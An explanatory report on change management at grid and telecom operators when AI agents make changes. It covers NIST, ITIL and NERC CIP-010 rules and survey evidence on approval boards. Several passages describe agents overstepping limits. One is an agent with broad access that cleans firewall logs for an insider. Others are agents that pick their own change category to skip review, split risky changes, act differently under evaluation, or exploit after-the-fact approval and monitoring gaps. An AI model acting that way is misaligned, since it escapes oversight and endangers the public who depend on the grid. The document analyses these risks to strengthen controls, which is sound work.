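# Change management rules for power grids and telecom networks when an AI agent makes the changes

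## What is change management, and what does an AI agent alter?

Change management is the process an organisation uses to request, assess, test, approve, carry out, check and record changes to its live systems. A change is anything added, removed or modified that could affect those systems, for example a software update, a new router setting or a new firewall rule. Banks and hospitals manage their computers this way, and so do the operators of power grids and telecom networks, where a mistaken change can cut off electricity or telephone service to a whole region.

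Much of the equipment that runs a grid is operational technology (OT). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the term for programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage other devices that do. This includes a computer that can open a circuit breaker, but not a payroll server.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's power plants and high-voltage lines. These standards are binding in the United States only after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, approves them, according to FERC's *Reliability Explainer*. They are also mandatory in most Canadian jurisdictions, according to NERC (2024). NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal with security, and one of them, CIP-010, covers changes to computer systems.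 National regulators oversee telecom operators under separate rules.

### The life of one change

Suppose a utility runs a transmission control centre, where staff monitor and switch high-voltage lines. One of its vendors wants to monitor the health of the servers it supplied, using a monitoring server on the vendor's own premises. The control centre's firewall drops all traffic that no rule permits, so the monitoring server cannot connect until somebody opens a port by adding a rule that lets the server's traffic reach one numbered entry point on one machine inside. The change is one line of configuration, but it creates a new way into the systems that run the grid.

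NIST (2019) divides a typical change into nine steps. The guidance was written for US federal agencies, though private companies may also use it. Organisations vary the steps and how rigorously they apply them, but the firewall change would go roughly as follows.

The process starts when an engineer files a request. NIST also allows requests to come from a user, a help desk or a manager, or to be prompted by a vendor's patch, a security alert or an automated scan. A useful request for a firewall rule gives the addresses at both ends, the protocol, the port number and the reason. ReliabilityFirst's *The Lighthouse*, compliance advice from one of the regional bodies that oversee NERC's standards, shows what counts as a reason at lower-risk sites. An operator who requests port 20000 for DNP3, a protocol common in grid equipment, must say what the traffic is for, such as communication with the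 historian (the database of past measurements) at the control centre, because naming the port and protocol does not justify the rule.

Somebody then rates the risk, which determines how much scrutiny the change gets. Organisations exempt or pre-approve some kinds of change. ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services, sorts changes into standard, normal and emergency. Opening a new port for an outside vendor would normally get a full security impact analysis, in which people who know the system ask what weaknesses the change introduces, how likely an attacker is to use them, how bad the result would be and whether existing protections still work. Here the main worry is what an intruder who had taken over the vendor's server could reach through the port. NIST counts this analysis among the most critical steps and says that change control improves security only when somebody does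 it.

The team then tests the rule on a spare firewall or a virtual copy to confirm that the vendor's server can connect, that other machines cannot, and that existing connections survive. Changes to OT need more care, because a reboot that would be a nuisance in an office network may be unacceptable in a control centre. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) calls for thorough testing and incremental deployment, with control engineers assessing changes alongside security and IT staff.

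Before asking for approval, the engineer also writes a rollback plan, which explains how to return the system to its earlier state. For the firewall, the plan could be as short as "delete the rule and reload last night's configuration", plus a note of who decides to roll back and how soon. Rolling back requires a record of the earlier state, so NIST advises organisations to keep earlier versions of the baseline configuration, the approved record of how the system should look.

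The request, the analysis and the test results now go to the approver, whoever has authority to allow the change. In NIST's model this is usually a configuration control board, a small group that can approve a change, refuse it or put it on hold. The board can also attach conditions, so it might accept the vendor's connection only if the utility logs every session.

An approved change waits for its implementation window, a period agreed in advance. The wait may be long because, according to NIST, OT outages often need to be planned days or weeks ahead. The utility would pick a time when there is no major line switching and someone who can reverse the change is available.

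After the engineer adds the rule, someone checks the result. This catches different faults from the earlier test, because a sound change can still be mistyped. If the engineer enters a block of 256 addresses when the request named one, the vendor's server will connect as intended, but 255 other machines could connect too. NIST treats a request as open until somebody confirms that the change went in without problems.

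Last, the staff update the baseline, close the request and review how the change went. A good review also includes setting a date to recheck the firewall rule, since such rules tend to stay in place after the vendor's contract ends. When an emergency leaves no time for the full process, NIST still expects the board to examine the change as soon as practical afterwards.

### What approval is for

Approval does several jobs at once, and they are easier to see separately.

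The most obvious purpose of approval is to catch faults. A reviewer who did not write the firewall rule may notice that it admits too many addresses, or that the vendor could get the same data without any inbound connection. Approval also coordinates work. The engineer who wants the port open on Tuesday may not know that another team plans to replace the firewall on Monday, or that the control room has frozen all changes because of a storm forecast. NIST points out that a change to one part of a system can affect others, and a board that sees all the requests is well placed to notice such conflicts.

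Change management also assigns responsibility. Once the board has approved the vendor's connection, the decision to accept its risk belongs to identifiable people with the authority to make it, not to whichever engineer was at the keyboard.

Finally, approval leaves a record that auditors can check. NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal systems includes one on configuration change, which CSF Tools' *CM-3* reproduces. Under this control, organisations explicitly consider the security and privacy impact of each controlled change when approving or disapproving it, document the decision, and retain records. Grid operators can use those records when NERC and FERC enforce the reliability standards through audits, spot checks and investigations. Penalties can exceed $1 million per day for each violation, although FERC applies the highest ones mainly to egregious cases. An auditor who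 arrives years after a decision has to rely on what the board wrote down.

Some of these jobs can be done without the others. A signature and a date are enough to create a record, and perhaps to establish who is responsible, but a sign-off can catch faults only if somebody has looked at the change.

Most change processes also require separation of duties, meaning that whoever requests or makes a change is not allowed to approve it. NIST requires at least one authorised person, independent of the requestor, to vet the change. Administrators and developers should not be able to propose a change and then approve it alone. A board of two may be enough for a small, low-impact system, while a high-impact one may need three or more. NIST would also let a vendor advise the board without a vote. This suits the firewall example, where the vendor knows best what its monitoring server needs but is also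 the party that wants the firewall opened.

The rule protects against dishonesty, since a corrupt insider would need an accomplice, and against ordinary error, since people are bad at seeing their own mistakes. It needs technical backing, because an engineer whose account can alter the firewall at any time can ignore the board's decision. NIST therefore pairs change control with access restrictions, which limit who can make which changes.

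### Scripts and agents

Operators automated changes long before language models existed. A script is a fixed list of commands. For example, a script that opens a firewall port takes an address and a port number, adds the rule, saves the configuration and stops. An engineer can read it line by line and run it on a test firewall, and it will do the same thing in the control centre if the inputs and starting state are the same. Scripts also fail, usually in situations their writer did not foresee, but the person approving a script can know beforehand how it behaves.

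An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and act through tools, without a person directing each step. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* similarly describes systems that plan and take autonomous actions affecting real-world systems or environments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds that agents can pursue goals that nobody has fully specified.

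That last property makes an agent useful, but it also creates problems. An engineer could tell an agent to connect the vendor's monitoring server without specifying how. The agent might read the firewall's configuration, discover that an older rule blocks the vendor's address, and have to choose between adding an exception, moving the older rule and deleting it. Nobody specified that choice beforehand, and the agent may choose differently next time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that identical-looking prompts can produce different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context or changes in the environment.

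Several groups have measured how large this variation is, though not on firewalls. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5, now an older model, attempted a set of computer tasks ten times each. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) reports steadier behaviour from ten locally run models working with particle physics software. Across five runs with the same prompts and settings, average scores hardly moved, but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs switched between pass and fail at least once. For change management, this switching matters more than the stable average, because an operator needs each particular firewall rule to be right.

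In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure separately how consistent an agent's outcomes are and how consistently it takes the same actions to reach them. They score outcome consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. To measure the consistency of actions, they compare the sequences from one run to the next, and they observe that varying sequences make compliance auditing harder. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

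More testing reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. Agents are also harder to test than scripts because, according to the Australian Signals Directorate guidance, they may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

People are also inconsistent. Two engineers given the vendor's request might write different rules, and either might make a mistake at the end of a long shift. Change management deals with this by having someone examine each change, which is feasible at the rate people make them. An agent varies in something like the way an engineer does, but its speed is closer to the script's, and the agencies caution that agents can outpace human monitoring.

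### Four places for an agent

How much of this matters depends on the agent's role. The agent can draft a change, carry out a change that someone else has approved, approve changes itself, or be the thing being changed. The rules treat these roles differently, so there is no single answer to whether AI is allowed in change management.

An agent disrupts the change management process least when it drafts changes. It writes the firewall rule, the risk analysis and the rollback plan, and people review them as they would a colleague's. The agent's inconsistency does limited harm because the approver receives a fixed text that they can read and have tested. NIST already accepts change requests that begin with a scan or a patch, so a request that begins with an agent fits easily into the existing process.

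An agent that carries out approved changes needs access to the live system, so access rules apply. NIST tells organisations to determine which individuals have privileged access and which of those may make which changes. An agent with this access can also make changes the board did not approve. In a scenario from Australian Signals Directorate guidance, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. One way to reduce this risk is to limit the agent to drafting commands, which the board approves exactly as written and an ordinary script runs.

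An agent that approves changes takes over the step that the rest of the process relies on. The utility might let an agent compare each requested port with a written policy and approve those that comply. The agencies allow for something like this, suggesting approval by multiple agents for moderate-stakes actions and adding human approval for high-stakes ones. Separation of duties becomes harder to interpret because NIST's independent "individual" was plainly a person, and two agents built on the same model may miss the same problems even if they have separate accounts.

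The agent is also software, with a model version, instructions, tools and permissions that somebody can alter. The agencies recommend versioning and rollback for agents, so that an operator can return to behaviour it knows to be good. NIST's guidance sets a precedent by putting the tools that check configurations under configuration control, because a faulty checker could approve unauthorised settings. If the utility's agent opens firewall ports, a new model version may change how it opens every later port, even though the firewall's configuration remains as the board last approved it.

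## What does ITIL let through without approving each change?

The British government started ITIL in the 1980s, and the certification company PeopleCert publishes it today. Utilities are not legally required to follow it, but many regulated companies use its vocabulary in their change processes.

Much of that spread happens through ticketing software, which companies use to log and track change requests. Jira Service Management, the product that Atlassian's *What is IT change management* describes, comes with workflows for ITIL's three types of change, so a company that buys it gets the categories too. An operator that pays another firm to run its servers can also write ITIL's process into the contract, so that skipping a step is a breach. Auditors add pressure too, because a company that follows a familiar framework can more easily answer their questions. The *Global Practice Guide* from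 the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) supplies such questions for assessing a company's change controls. Regulators also use the terms. When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed technology changes at financial firms, it compared standard, major and emergency changes and looked at how well the firms' change advisory boards worked.

### The three types of change

ITIL 4, launched in 2019, calls change management "change enablement". According to its practice guide, as quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, the purpose is to maximise the number of successful changes by assessing their risks, authorising them and managing their schedule.

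A change authority is the person or group who authorises a change, according to BMC, a maker of IT management software. It could be a team, a supervisor, a chief executive, a customer or a regulator. Earlier versions of ITIL relied on the change advisory board (CAB), which meets to review proposed changes, much like the configuration control board in NIST's model. According to MKC Training's *ITIL 4’s Move from Change Management to Change Enablement*, ITIL 4 replaced the CAB model with the change authority and delegated authority. Many organisations still have a CAB, but under ITIL 4 it is one of several possible approvers.

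A standard change is a routine, low-risk change that follows a documented procedure. Atlassian's examples are adding memory, creating a new database instance and replacing a failing router with an identical working one. At Metro State, an American university, the *Change Management* rules require a standard change to have a defined trigger and tasks that are "well known, documented and proven". Once the change managers approve the procedure, staff may follow it whenever the trigger occurs.

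A normal change has no pre-approved procedure, so somebody has to assess, schedule and authorise it. The effort put into these steps should match the risk. Switching to a new data centre might go to the change advisory board (CAB), while a colleague could approve a small configuration change in minutes.

An emergency change cannot wait, usually because a service is down or a security hole needs a patch. A smaller group quickly decides whether to approve it, and BMC describes scheduling and documentation as low priorities.

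The definition of a change authority mentions only people, but organisations already let software decide some cases. According to Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a newer version of the university's rules, ITIL 4 encourages organisations to decentralise authorisation, for example to peer review or automated testing. Atlassian describes low-risk normal changes that go ahead based on automated checks. This fits the definition if a person has delegated the decision to the test and remains answerable for it.

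ITIL Version 5, released in February 2026, did not settle how far such delegation can go. Its certification scheme has nine core modules and an extra one on AI governance, according to *ITIL Version 5*, a training company's guide. But the practice guides, which give the detailed advice on approving changes, were not revised for the launch. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, by an author who works with PeopleCert, reports that their revision is planned for the second half of 2026 and will include the "addition of established AI use" to selected practices. The word "established" suggests that the edits will describe how companies already use AI more than set new permissions or limits for agents. Anyone who applied ITIL to an agent when Version 5 came out therefore had to use a guide from 2020, when language models could not yet operate a firewall.

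### Approving a type of change

A standard change has standing authorisation, which means that somebody approves a whole class of changes once, in advance. NERC's grid standards leave room for something similar. Atlassian explains that the procedure has already passed a risk assessment, so assessing every repetition would add nothing. According to BMC, the organisation assesses the risk when it creates the procedure and again only if the procedure changes. Some companies report that they can automate as many as 70% of their standard changes.

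Changes were going live without individual approval long before AI agents, and this was reasonable because they followed a fixed procedure. If technicians have replaced a hundred failed routers with identical ones using the same twelve steps, the next replacement should bring few surprises.

An agent that plans its own steps removes that assurance. Suppose the utility pre-approves "restore a failed router" and assigns it to an agent. On Monday the agent loads the saved configuration onto a spare. On Thursday it finds that the spare runs newer software, so it changes two settings and temporarily moves traffic to another link. Both jobs have the same name and trigger, but Thursday's steps are neither documented nor proven. A modified procedure needs a new risk assessment, and an agent that plans each job from scratch may modify the procedure every time.

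A record of past successes only partly makes up for this. An agent may succeed at a task once and fail when repeating it, as the GPT-5 agent in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* often did. One successful run is therefore weaker evidence that the next will succeed than it would be for a script.

An operator could still fit an agent into the category by limiting it to diagnosing the fault and choosing from a list of approved procedures, which ordinary scripts would carry out. Even with fixed steps, a script that opens a firewall port can be harmless or dangerous depending on the address the agent supplies, so the approval would have to cover the permitted inputs as well as the steps.

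A looser arrangement would define the class by its limits, for example by letting the agent alter any setting on the network switches in one office building as long as automated tests pass and a rollback is ready. This is hard to reconcile with "well known, documented and proven", since nobody knows the steps beforehand. It fits better among low-risk normal changes, where automated checks can examine each change after the agent has written it. The label matters because a standard change gets no new risk assessment, while a normal change gets at least an automated one.

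### Who decides the category

When some categories of change skip review, assigning a change to one of them may be the only decision anyone makes about it. If somebody files the vendor's new inbound port as a "routine firewall update", it will reach the live firewall as fast as a truly routine update. An agent that both writes a change and picks its category in effect decides whether anybody reviews it.

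PagerDuty, which sells software for handling incidents, has built its process for agents' code changes around this problem. Before work starts, a classifier uses the request and the agent's plan to label the type of work and its level of impact, so that high-risk work gets more oversight. A second classifier labels the finished change in the same way, confirming or correcting the first label. The second check is sensible because an agent can begin with a harmless plan and end up doing something else. A combination of type and impact becomes eligible for automatic approval only after PagerDuty has observed enough examples of it.

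PagerDuty also considers how often reviewers approve changes of that kind without alterations. Reviewers who sign off properly but examine nothing also approve changes without alterations, so a period of nominal approval would look like a good record and could earn the category its exemption.

People also adapt to the criteria. Stark reports that under an automatic approval policy at the software company Ona, large, unfocused changes were more likely to go to human review, so engineers began writing smaller ones. Merged changes per developer rose from 34 a month to 96. Stark counts the smaller changes as a benefit, and they are easier to check. But the same incentive could lead a person or an agent to split one risky change into pieces that each qualify for automatic approval. Risk ratings can also slip as a project proceeds. The Canadian telecom operator Rogers had come to rate a change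 as low-risk before it took down the company's national network in 2022.

Extending separation of duties to the choice of category would help. Someone other than the proposer, or a separate tool, would choose the category after reading the change itself and not just the proposer's description.

### What approval boards achieve

The best-known evidence against having boards approve changes comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that joined Google Cloud in 2018 and surveys people who build and run software. It is unrelated to the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, also abbreviated DORA.

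*Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, found that approval by an outside body, such as a manager or CAB, was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair. Kosli, a software vendor that dismisses CABs as "risk theatre", quotes the passage. According to DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, the 2019 State of DevOps report similarly found that heavyweight outside approval hurt delivery performance, and it found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

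DORA attributes this partly to the size of releases. When approval is slow, changes pile up and go out together. If thirty firewall rules go live in one night and the historian loses its connection, any of the thirty could be the cause. CAB members may also be too far from the work to understand what a change will do. DORA recommends review by a colleague during development, which satisfies separation of duties, along with automated tests and monitoring. It would keep the CAB for coordinating teams and making business decisions that trade speed against risk.

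This evidence is weaker than it first appears because it comes from survey respondents describing both their organisation's approval process and its results, which can reveal a correlation but can't establish its cause. DORA itself warns that organisations often respond to unstable systems by adding approvals. If organisations with unstable systems create approval boards and the boards then reduce failures, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation between boards and failures.

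The FCA's 2021 review looked at changes that financial firms made in 2019. CABs approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board had not rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The regulator suggested that the boards might be doing "flight control" more than assurance, as Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports. That would mean they kept changes from colliding but did little to establish that each one was sound.

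Pinsent Masons reports that about 1.6% of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of major changes and 1.5% of emergency changes. Emergency changes did no worse than changes overall, even though there is little time to review them. The FCA thought this might be because firms are more alert to risk in an emergency.

The boards may still have been useful. Engineers who expect hard questions may prepare better or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting, and neither effect would appear in a rejection rate. Major changes are also more complex, so we can't tell from their higher failure rate how many would have failed without a board.

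The same review also supports strong oversight. Firms with longer-established governance arrangements had higher change success rates, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Simmons & Simmons quote figures showing that failed changes were the root cause of 7.4% of all customer-facing incidents but 24% of the high-severity ones. A process that catches a few bad changes could therefore be worth a good deal of delay.

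Forrester's *The New Change Management* helps to reconcile these results. It found that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability, but that referring every change to a CAB had no correlation with availability or the failure rate. This suggests that the mistake is sending every change to the CAB regardless of risk. The FCA's suggestions were similar. Morgan Lewis' *FCA publishes report on implementing technology change* (2021) lists among them a more thorough approach to risk review and automated approval for smaller operational changes.

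Grid operators have reasons to keep heavier approval than a software company would. DORA's alternative depends on releasing small changes often and on quickly detecting and correcting the bad ones. A control centre that plans its outages weeks ahead cannot release often, and deleting a bad firewall rule does not undo a blackout it has caused. An average failure rate is also a poor guide to the rare failures that a grid operator most needs to prevent.

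### Stability after AI adoption

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that in the 2024 survey of software teams, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% drop in throughput, the rate at which changes reach users. It was also associated with a 7.2% rise in instability, which covers failed releases and the unplanned work that follows them.

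For the 2025 edition, the researchers surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. They scored respondents on how much they relied on AI, how far they trusted its output and how often they turned to it to solve problems. They estimated how results differed between people who used AI to different degrees but had the same traits, environment and processes. Throughput was now higher among those who used AI more, but instability was also higher.

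The researchers also tested the argument that faster teams can tolerate more failures because they fix them sooner. They found no evidence for it. Instability was still just as closely tied to worse products and more burnout. They describe all these results as comparisons, not proven effects. The survey's respondents most often used AI through chat and predictive text, so the survey is only indirect evidence about agents that can change a live network themselves.

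DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) introduces the term "verification tax" for the time developers spend reviewing generated code, and warns that testing and change approval must scale with the volume of code. Its sample calculation assumes that the failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, and puts the cost of that rise at $344,000 in downtime, as InfoQ (2026) reports.

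Companies' own data from 2026 are less consistent. *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, by Faros, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, uses records from 22,000 developers. It reports that incidents per code change rose by about 243% and the median time in review by 441%. At the software company Honeycomb, incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026, or 2.9 times as many, while the number of code changes grew to about 2.5 times its earlier level. The Faros figures imply that each change became much riskier, whereas Honeycomb's imply that incidents rose mainly because there were more changes, with roughly the same risk per change.

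*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analysed more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Success rates on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were repairing breakages sooner. But most teams were still not delivering any faster, because reviewing and integrating changes remained much harder than starting them.

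The number of changes is a problem for a CAB even if each one is as safe as before. O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)* notes that large organisations commonly have dozens or hundreds of changes a day, too many for a weekly meeting. A board that considers 40 changes in two hours has three minutes for each. If the number grows to two and a half times as many, as it did at Honeycomb, each change gets 72 seconds. The easiest way to shorten the agenda is then to reclassify more changes as standard, whether or not their steps are fixed.

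## Do the grid cyber security rules require a person to approve each change?

NERC's change standard, CIP-010-4, does not require a person to approve each change, and neither does its replacement, CIP-010-5. CIP-010-4, in force since October 2022, requires operators to authorise certain changes but does not specify who must do so. One of its examples of acceptable evidence is an approval for each change by an individual or group. CIP-010-5, which becomes mandatory in 2028, drops that example and adds a new one, a record that authorises a system to make changes automatically.

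Both versions protect BES Cyber Systems, the computer systems whose failure or misuse could disturb the bulk electric system (BES). Operators rate these systems as high, medium or low impact. The rules on changes cover only the high- and medium-impact systems and their supporting equipment, such as firewalls. If the control centre in the firewall example is rated high impact, every requirement applies to it.

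### What operators must do now

The purpose of NERC's *CIP-010-4* is to prevent and detect unauthorised changes. Operators do this by comparing each machine, or group of machines, with its baseline configuration, which must record five things:

- the operating system, or the firmware where there is no separate operating system
- commercial or open-source software that somebody installed intentionally
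- custom software, which can include the operator's own scripts
- the ports that other machines can reach over the network
- the security patches applied

NERC's *Final Draft of CIP-010-5* (2024) shows the operator's existing duties for changes that depart from the baseline, alongside their replacements. Before such a change, the operator must identify which security controls required by CIP-005 (network perimeter) and CIP-007 (security of individual systems) it could affect. If the system is high impact, the operator must also test the change first where technically feasible, either on a test system that models the baseline or carefully on the live one. After the change, the operator must verify that the controls still work, document the results, and update the baseline within 30 days. If the change involves new software, the operator must also check that the software came from its supposed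 source and hasn't been tampered with. Operators of high-impact systems must also look for unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days and investigate any they find.

The duty to approve is one sentence, which requires operators to "authorize and document changes that deviate from the existing baseline configuration". It does not specify who must authorize a change or whether that must be a person.

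NERC's example of evidence is more specific. It describes a change request "for each change", with an electronic authorisation "performed by the individual or group with the authority to authorize the change". The example was written with people in mind, but operators may instead offer documentation that they performed the change in accordance with the requirement. The standard's background section says the examples should not be treated as a complete list. It also says the term "documented processes" implies no particular approval structure beyond what the requirements state.

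An operator that let software approve baseline changes would therefore not go against the wording of CIP-010-4, but it would have to satisfy an auditor without the kind of record that NERC gives as an example.

MRO's *Standard Application Guide CIP-010-2* (2020) is non-binding advice that experts from several utilities wrote for the Midwest Reliability Organization, one of NERC's regional bodies. It covers an older version of the standard, but the sentence on authorisation is the same. The experts took that sentence to mean that approval should come before the change, and that the approver should know enough about the change to decide.

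They also debated whether an operator could approve routine, repeated changes in advance. They thought the wording might allow it but did not generally recommend it, because auditors might disagree and the operator could struggle to show that the practice was rigorous enough. They also noted that nobody would be in a position to postpone a change that clashed with other work. According to the guide, operators who approve changes in advance anyway should review and renew that approval periodically.

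CIP-010 does not require separation of duties, so the guide recommends it only as a tip. The guide also says approvers should be close enough to the work to assess the risk. DORA found that distant approval boards have trouble doing this.

### What counts as a change under CIP-010-5

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), or Order No. 919, approved CIP-010-5 and ten other revised CIP standards in March 2026. The order took effect on 26 May (Federal Register, 2026). Operators have until 2028 to comply, but they can switch early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, if they notify their regional body. The earliest of these dates fell in late November 2026, so some operators may already be working under the new rules.

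Part 1.1 of NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires operators to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" serving CIP-005 or CIP-007. Each operator identifies which of its controls serve those standards. Physical and procedural controls are outside the scope. Operators no longer have to keep a baseline.

NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) explains the drafting team's choices with examples. A user who changes a password needs no authorisation, but an administrator who changes the password policy does. Regular updates to a malware scanner's list of known threats are out of scope, but changes to how the scanner fetches updates or raises alerts are in scope. NERC states that the rationale is not mandatory or enforceable, so an auditor can consult the examples but is not bound by them.

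The drafters rejected a longer list of covered settings because it would need revising as technology changed. The general wording they chose should need fewer revisions, but it is harder to apply. Software can easily check whether a change installs a patch or opens a port, but deciding whether a change alters the behaviour of a security control may take judgement. If the person or agent making the change decides that it does not, nobody has to authorise it. ITIL users face the same problem when somebody files a risky change as a standard one. An operator could avoid it by treating everything its agent does as in scope.

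Both versions of CIP-010 leave out some important changes. For example, if an engineer or an agent raises the load at which a control room alarm sounds, this could delay the response to an overloaded line. The alarm setting is neither part of the old baseline nor a cyber security control, so CIP-010 does not require anyone to authorise the change, although other reliability standards or the utility's own procedures may.

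The new version keeps most of the checks around an authorised change. Operators of high-impact systems must still test changes beforehand, except in "CIP Exceptional Circumstances", NERC's term for a defined set of emergencies. Operators must also verify the source and integrity of new software. Under Part 1.4, they must confirm that the change has not harmed the security controls it altered. The drafters intended operators to do this before closing the change, and expect them to repair any harm they find.

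Operators of high-impact systems must still check for unauthorised changes every 35 days, but now they monitor at least one security control in each of seven categories:

- whether other machines can reach the system over the network
- how virtual machines share processors and memory
- software and patches
- malware protection
- security logging and alerts
- authentication methods, such as password policies
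- which accounts are enabled or disabled

Software can produce the evidence for much of this. NERC's examples include logs from systems that automatically correct faulty security settings, and system-generated proof that a control still behaves as required.

### From authorising changes to authorising systems

The biggest difference for AI agents is in the examples of evidence for Part 1.1. NERC deleted from them the references to an individual or group with authority and to an authorisation for each change. The new examples are records that document the authorisation, and "Change records authorizing systems to automate changes to Applicable Systems".

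With the second kind of record, an operator approves the system that makes the changes and may have no separate approval for any individual change. This is a standing authorisation, like the one behind an ITIL standard change, except that ITIL's version covers a fixed procedure. NERC's example covers a system and does not specify how predictable it must be.

The drafters had virtual machines in mind. A virtual machine is a software version of a computer, and it exists only as a file when it isn't running. An operator might keep one for troubleshooting and leave it switched off for months while its software goes out of date. When someone starts it, the operator's network can hold it in an isolated segment, where a checking system compares it with a policy, such as a minimum patch level. If the machine fails the check, the system can send it instructions for repairing itself. The machine is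 then checked again and joins the live network only if it passes.

Under CIP-010-4, a patch that a machine installed automatically when it started would deviate from the machine's baseline. Somebody would need to authorise and document the patch, then update the baseline within 30 days, even if the machine ran for only an hour. The drafters did not think that recording the time of every automatic patch improved security. They wanted operators to authorise these startup changes in advance.

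Containers caused a similar difficulty. A container packages an application with everything it needs to run, and management software can start it on whichever server is most suitable. A baseline that lists the software installed on each server makes little sense when applications move between servers without being installed in the usual way. Many virtual machines can also start from one shared "parent" image. When an operator patches the parent, each copy picks up the patch the next time it starts, so a single decision produces dozens of changes.

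In all these cases, a person chooses the intended outcome, and software produces it on many machines at unpredictable times. The person who approves the parent image can test it and know what every copy will contain. NERC's drafters describe the automatic checks as "policy driven", meaning an administrator sets the conditions a machine has to meet. Neither CIP-010-5 nor their rationale for it mentions AI.

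FERC's reasons for approving the standards were also about virtualisation, which it expected to bring security benefits and more flexibility in responding to threats. It called the revised standards "forward-looking" but did not discuss the example about authorising systems. FERC therefore accepted the wording, but its approval does not show that it considered what the wording would allow an AI agent to do.

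### Approval after the change

Part 1.1 has no deadline for authorisation. The drafters left one out deliberately because a grid operator may need to make an urgent repair when there is no time to file a request, and requiring approval first would make that repair a violation. They still expect the operator to authorise an emergency change afterwards.

That limit to emergencies appears only in the non-binding rationale. Part 1.1 treats all changes alike, so on a literal reading an operator could authorise a routine change after making it. The equivalent sentence in CIP-010-4 has no deadline either, though MRO's experts assumed that approval would normally come first. They suggested allowing verbal approval in emergencies, with a written record as soon as practical. They also advised operators to track how often staff used the emergency route, in case they were using it to make up for poor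 planning.

Agents make that advice more important. Suppose an agent watches for lost connections at the control centre and repairs them within seconds. It could treat every fault as urgent, and a supervisor might arrive each morning to find twenty changes waiting for authorisation. Since the changes would already be in place and apparently working, the supervisor's easiest response would be to approve them all. Even if the supervisor had a bad firewall rule removed, that would not undo whatever the rule had let through overnight.

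The testing requirement limits this practice on high-impact systems. NERC requires a test before any change covered by Part 1.1 goes live, except during CIP Exceptional Circumstances. An agent that skipped the test to restore a connection faster would put its operator in violation, even if somebody approved the change an hour later. Operators of medium-impact systems have no equivalent duty to test first.

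### The vendor's port under each version

The vendor in the firewall example wants its monitoring server to reach a machine inside the control centre. Suppose that machine already accepts connections on the required port because local staff use it, so the port is in the machine's baseline. The new firewall rule lets an outside company use the port too, but it does not change the software, patches or open ports on the machine or the firewall. On a literal reading of CIP-010-4, the rule is not a baseline change and does not need authorisation under that standard. CIP-005 still applies to the perimeter, and a careful utility would put the rule through its change process anyway.

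In a similar example from MRO's guide, changing a machine's network address does not technically affect the baseline, but it could move the machine outside its protected network and expose it to direct remote access. CIP-010-5's drafters also thought the five baseline elements were too narrow. They wanted operators to manage changes to access policies and to the settings that keep virtual machines separate, which the baseline did not include.

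The new firewall rule clearly needs authorisation under CIP-010-5, because the drafters name changes to perimeter firewall rules as an example of what Part 1.1 covers. The table compares the firewall rule with other changes the utility might make for the same vendor, based on a literal reading of both standards.

| Change | Needs authorisation under CIP-010-4 | Needs authorisation under CIP-010-5 | In the 35-day check under CIP-010-5 |
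|---|---|---|---|
| Let the vendor through the firewall to a port already in use | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Install the vendor's software, which opens a new port | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turn off security logging on the machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relax the password policy for the machine | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the password on the vendor's account | No | No | No |

Under the rules in the first row, operators must authorise changes to both CIP-005 and CIP-007 controls, but the 35-day check covers only CIP-007 controls. The drafters narrowed the check because they doubted that automated tools could monitor everything that needs authorisation. As a result, an agent could add a perimeter firewall rule without authorisation, and the operator could complete every required check without finding it. A utility is free to monitor its perimeter rules as well, and has good reason to if it uses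 an agent on its firewall.

The new version thus extends authorisation to more kinds of change but loosens the link between each change and its own approval. Under CIP-010-4, the example of evidence for installing the vendor's software is an approval of that installation. Under CIP-010-5, the utility might authorise an agent in January to manage vendor connections, and that record could be the only authorisation when the agent opens the port in March.

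### Could an operator authorise an agent once?

A utility that wanted to do this could make a reasonable case from the wording. An AI agent that opens firewall ports is, in the ordinary sense, a system that automates changes. NERC capitalises the terms it has defined, and "systems" is lower-case in the key phrase, so no technical definition excludes an agent. CIP-010-5 also lets operators manage changes "individually or by group", which would make little sense if each change needed its own approval. The deletion of "for each change" supports the same reading.

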